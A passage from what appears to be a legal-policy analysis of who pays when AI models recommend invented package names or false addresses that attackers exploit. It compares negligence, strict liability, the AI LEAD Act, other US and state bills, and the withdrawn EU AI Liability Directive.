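Mandatory testing would prevent developers from choosing not to look for predictable errors. Ramakrishnan concludes that the law must require developers to investigate their models' risks and independent parties must check the work. For invented names, a rule could require every developer to sample each release's output and report recurring names to the registries. Regulators would have to keep updating the test, or developers would learn to pass it without reducing the error.

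He also considers financial penalties, such as extra damages for a developer that fails to investigate or disclose harm. Doubling the damages for a developer that didn't investigate would raise its cost from $400,000 to $800,000. That is still less than the $1,220,000 it expects to pay if it investigates and doesn't fix the problem, so the penalty alone wouldn't change its decision where blocking is expensive.

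Protected disclosure works better in this example. Suppose plaintiffs can't use a list that the developer has sent to the registries, and the registries block enough names to stop half of the attacks. The developer pays $20,000 for sampling and expects to pay $200,000 in damages, which makes reporting cheaper than any other choice. Victims would lose valuable evidence, but the law could limit that loss by protecting only the report, so that they could still sample the model themselves. It could also end the protection if the developer went on recommending a package it knew to be malicious.

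Insurance could help if insurers checked for precautions. To cover expected damages, an insurer would charge at least $400,000 to a developer that doesn't look and could charge as little as $50,000 to one that looks and blocks. The difference is more than the blocklist costs. But the insurer must see the test results to set the price, and plaintiffs might then demand them too. Ramakrishnan cites work by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who use the experience of cybersecurity to argue that liability and insurance can improve AI safety only to a limited extent.

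### The AI LEAD Act

The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* is the federal bill that would most clearly help the victims. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced it in September 2025. *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (Senator Josh Hawley's office, 2025) quotes Hawley asking why AI should be different from a defective toy car that injures a child.

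Section 3(8)(C) is decisive because it counts "financial or reputational injury" as harm, which avoids the economic loss rule. Under section 101(a)(4), a developer is strictly liable for a product that is unreasonably dangerous "when used or misused in a reasonably foreseeable manner". The programmer and the consumer both used the product normally. The tool maker would also count as a developer because it designed the agent.

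Unlike the European directive, the bill has no provision for cases where a third party's crime contributes to the harm. It requires proximate cause, so courts would probably apply the existing rules on superseding causes. Section 101(b)(3) would help plaintiffs who sue over careless design by allowing an inference that a defect caused the harm if incidents of that kind ordinarily result from defects and other causes weren't solely responsible. In both running cases, the attacker's crime is only one of the causes, so it wouldn't rule out this inference.

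Section 301 of the bill lets individuals and classes of individuals sue but doesn't mention companies, so the retailer would probably have no claim, even though the bill's headings refer to harm to businesses. The retailer might even be liable itself. It counts as a "deployer" because it uses the agent, and section 302(a) lets victims hold a deployer liable in the developer's place if the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach. Businesses would therefore have a reason to avoid agents from obscure companies. Section 201 would stop a chatbot's terms of use from unreasonably limiting the consumer's claim.

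The bill has made little progress. Two more sponsors joined in March 2026, according to PolicyRisk. The only enacted law in Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), updated in August, was the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which covers intimate images shared without consent. The bill will lapse if it hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Durbin is retiring, so someone else would have to lead the effort in the next Congress.

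### Other plans in Congress

Lori Trahan, a House Democrat from Massachusetts, released a draft of the CLAIM Act in October 2026. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that it would make it easier for third parties to sue developers when the developers' agents cause harm. The retailer's customers are third parties, so the draft could help them if the final text treats installing an attacker's package as harm caused by the agent. The consumer would have more difficulty because they used the chatbot directly.

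Hawley and the Democratic senator Chris Murphy have introduced a bill that would make the developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking incidents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). Its supporters are worried about attacks by "rogue AI agents", according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. A law about hacking by agents probably wouldn't cover the retailer's case, because its agent let an attacker in but didn't attack anyone.

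Senators were also negotiating a broader law in September. *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026) describes a duty of care aimed at "catastrophic risks", a phrase that would exclude both running cases. The commerce secretary could require developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that a separate framework from the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee also concerns "catastrophic" risks.

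### State laws and federal preemption

The Senate draft could leave victims worse off. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that it would override state AI laws. Negligence claims rest on general tort law, so they would survive if the override covered only statutes about AI. If it also covered court judgments about how developers design their models, victims could lose their state claims and get nothing in return. The AI LEAD Act avoids this because section 304 displaces only conflicting state law and lets states offer stronger protection.

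Earlier attempts at preemption went less far. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order can't abolish a state's tort law.

Few state laws would help either victim, and none of the laws or bills described here covers a false bank address. California's AB 316 stops a company from blaming its AI system's autonomy, but it doesn't create a new claim. The state's SB 53 makes large developers publish their safety plans for catastrophic risks, a term that Section 22757.11 of the Business and Professions Code limits to incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. California also lets people sue over certain injuries from companion chatbots, and bills in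 Florida and Michigan would do so for minors.

A 2025 Rhode Island bill, S 358, proposed strict liability for developers when a model injures people who weren't using it, a group that includes the retailer's customers but not the consumer. The bill did not become law that year.

### Principles, prevention and a withdrawn directive

The American Law Institute began a project on civil liability for AI in 2024, led by the law professor Mark Geistfeld. It will produce nonbinding principles to advise courts and legislatures. The project has no final text yet, so it can't settle whether a developer is liable for a crime that exploits an error in its model.

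Congress could also pass a law aimed only at prevention. Such a law might require leading developers to assess their risks and accept outside testing, and it might let the government block risky training. The law wouldn't compensate either victim. The risk assessments could uncover recurring false names, but only if the law counted ordinary fraud among the risks.

The European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. Article 4 would have let courts presume that a developer's fault caused the model's output or its failure to produce one. Victims would still have had to prove the fault and show that the output caused their damage, even though a criminal was also involved. National law would have continued to determine which losses could be compensated, so the directive could have helped a consumer in France much more than one in Germany.

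### The rules compared

The table assumes that the false name recurs and that the attacker has disappeared.

| Rule | Who pays in the installation case | Who pays in the login case | What victims must prove | Precautions the rule rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing American negligence law | Tool maker and developer, where courts allow claims for stolen data | Usually nobody | Duty, carelessness, causation and a covered loss | Those that cost less than the harm they prevent |
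| Ramakrishnan's extended negligence | Tool maker, developer or both | Developer | A clear malfunction and causation, after which a jury may infer carelessness | The same, plus keeping proof of them |
| Weil's strict liability | Probably nobody | Probably nobody | Abnormal danger and the kind of harm that makes it abnormal | Those that reduce the largest risks |
| Sharkey's product liability | Usually nobody, as the loss is financial | Usually nobody, for the same reason | A defect, causation and a covered loss | Safer design and monitoring after release |
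| AI LEAD Act | Tool maker, developer or both | Developer | A defect or carelessness, and proximate cause | Any that cost less than the damages they avoid |
| Ng's liability for applications only | Tool maker, if existing law covers the loss | Developer, on the same condition | The same as under existing law | Checks built into the product |
| Mandatory testing alone | Nobody | Nobody | Nothing, since a regulator enforces the rule | Sampling and reporting |

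Testing rules and liability can also reinforce each other. Under section 101(b)(4) of the AI LEAD Act, courts would treat a product that breaks a safety regulation as defective with respect to the risks the regulation addresses. If a regulator required developers to sample their models for recurring false names, a developer that skipped the test would also have a weaker defense in court.
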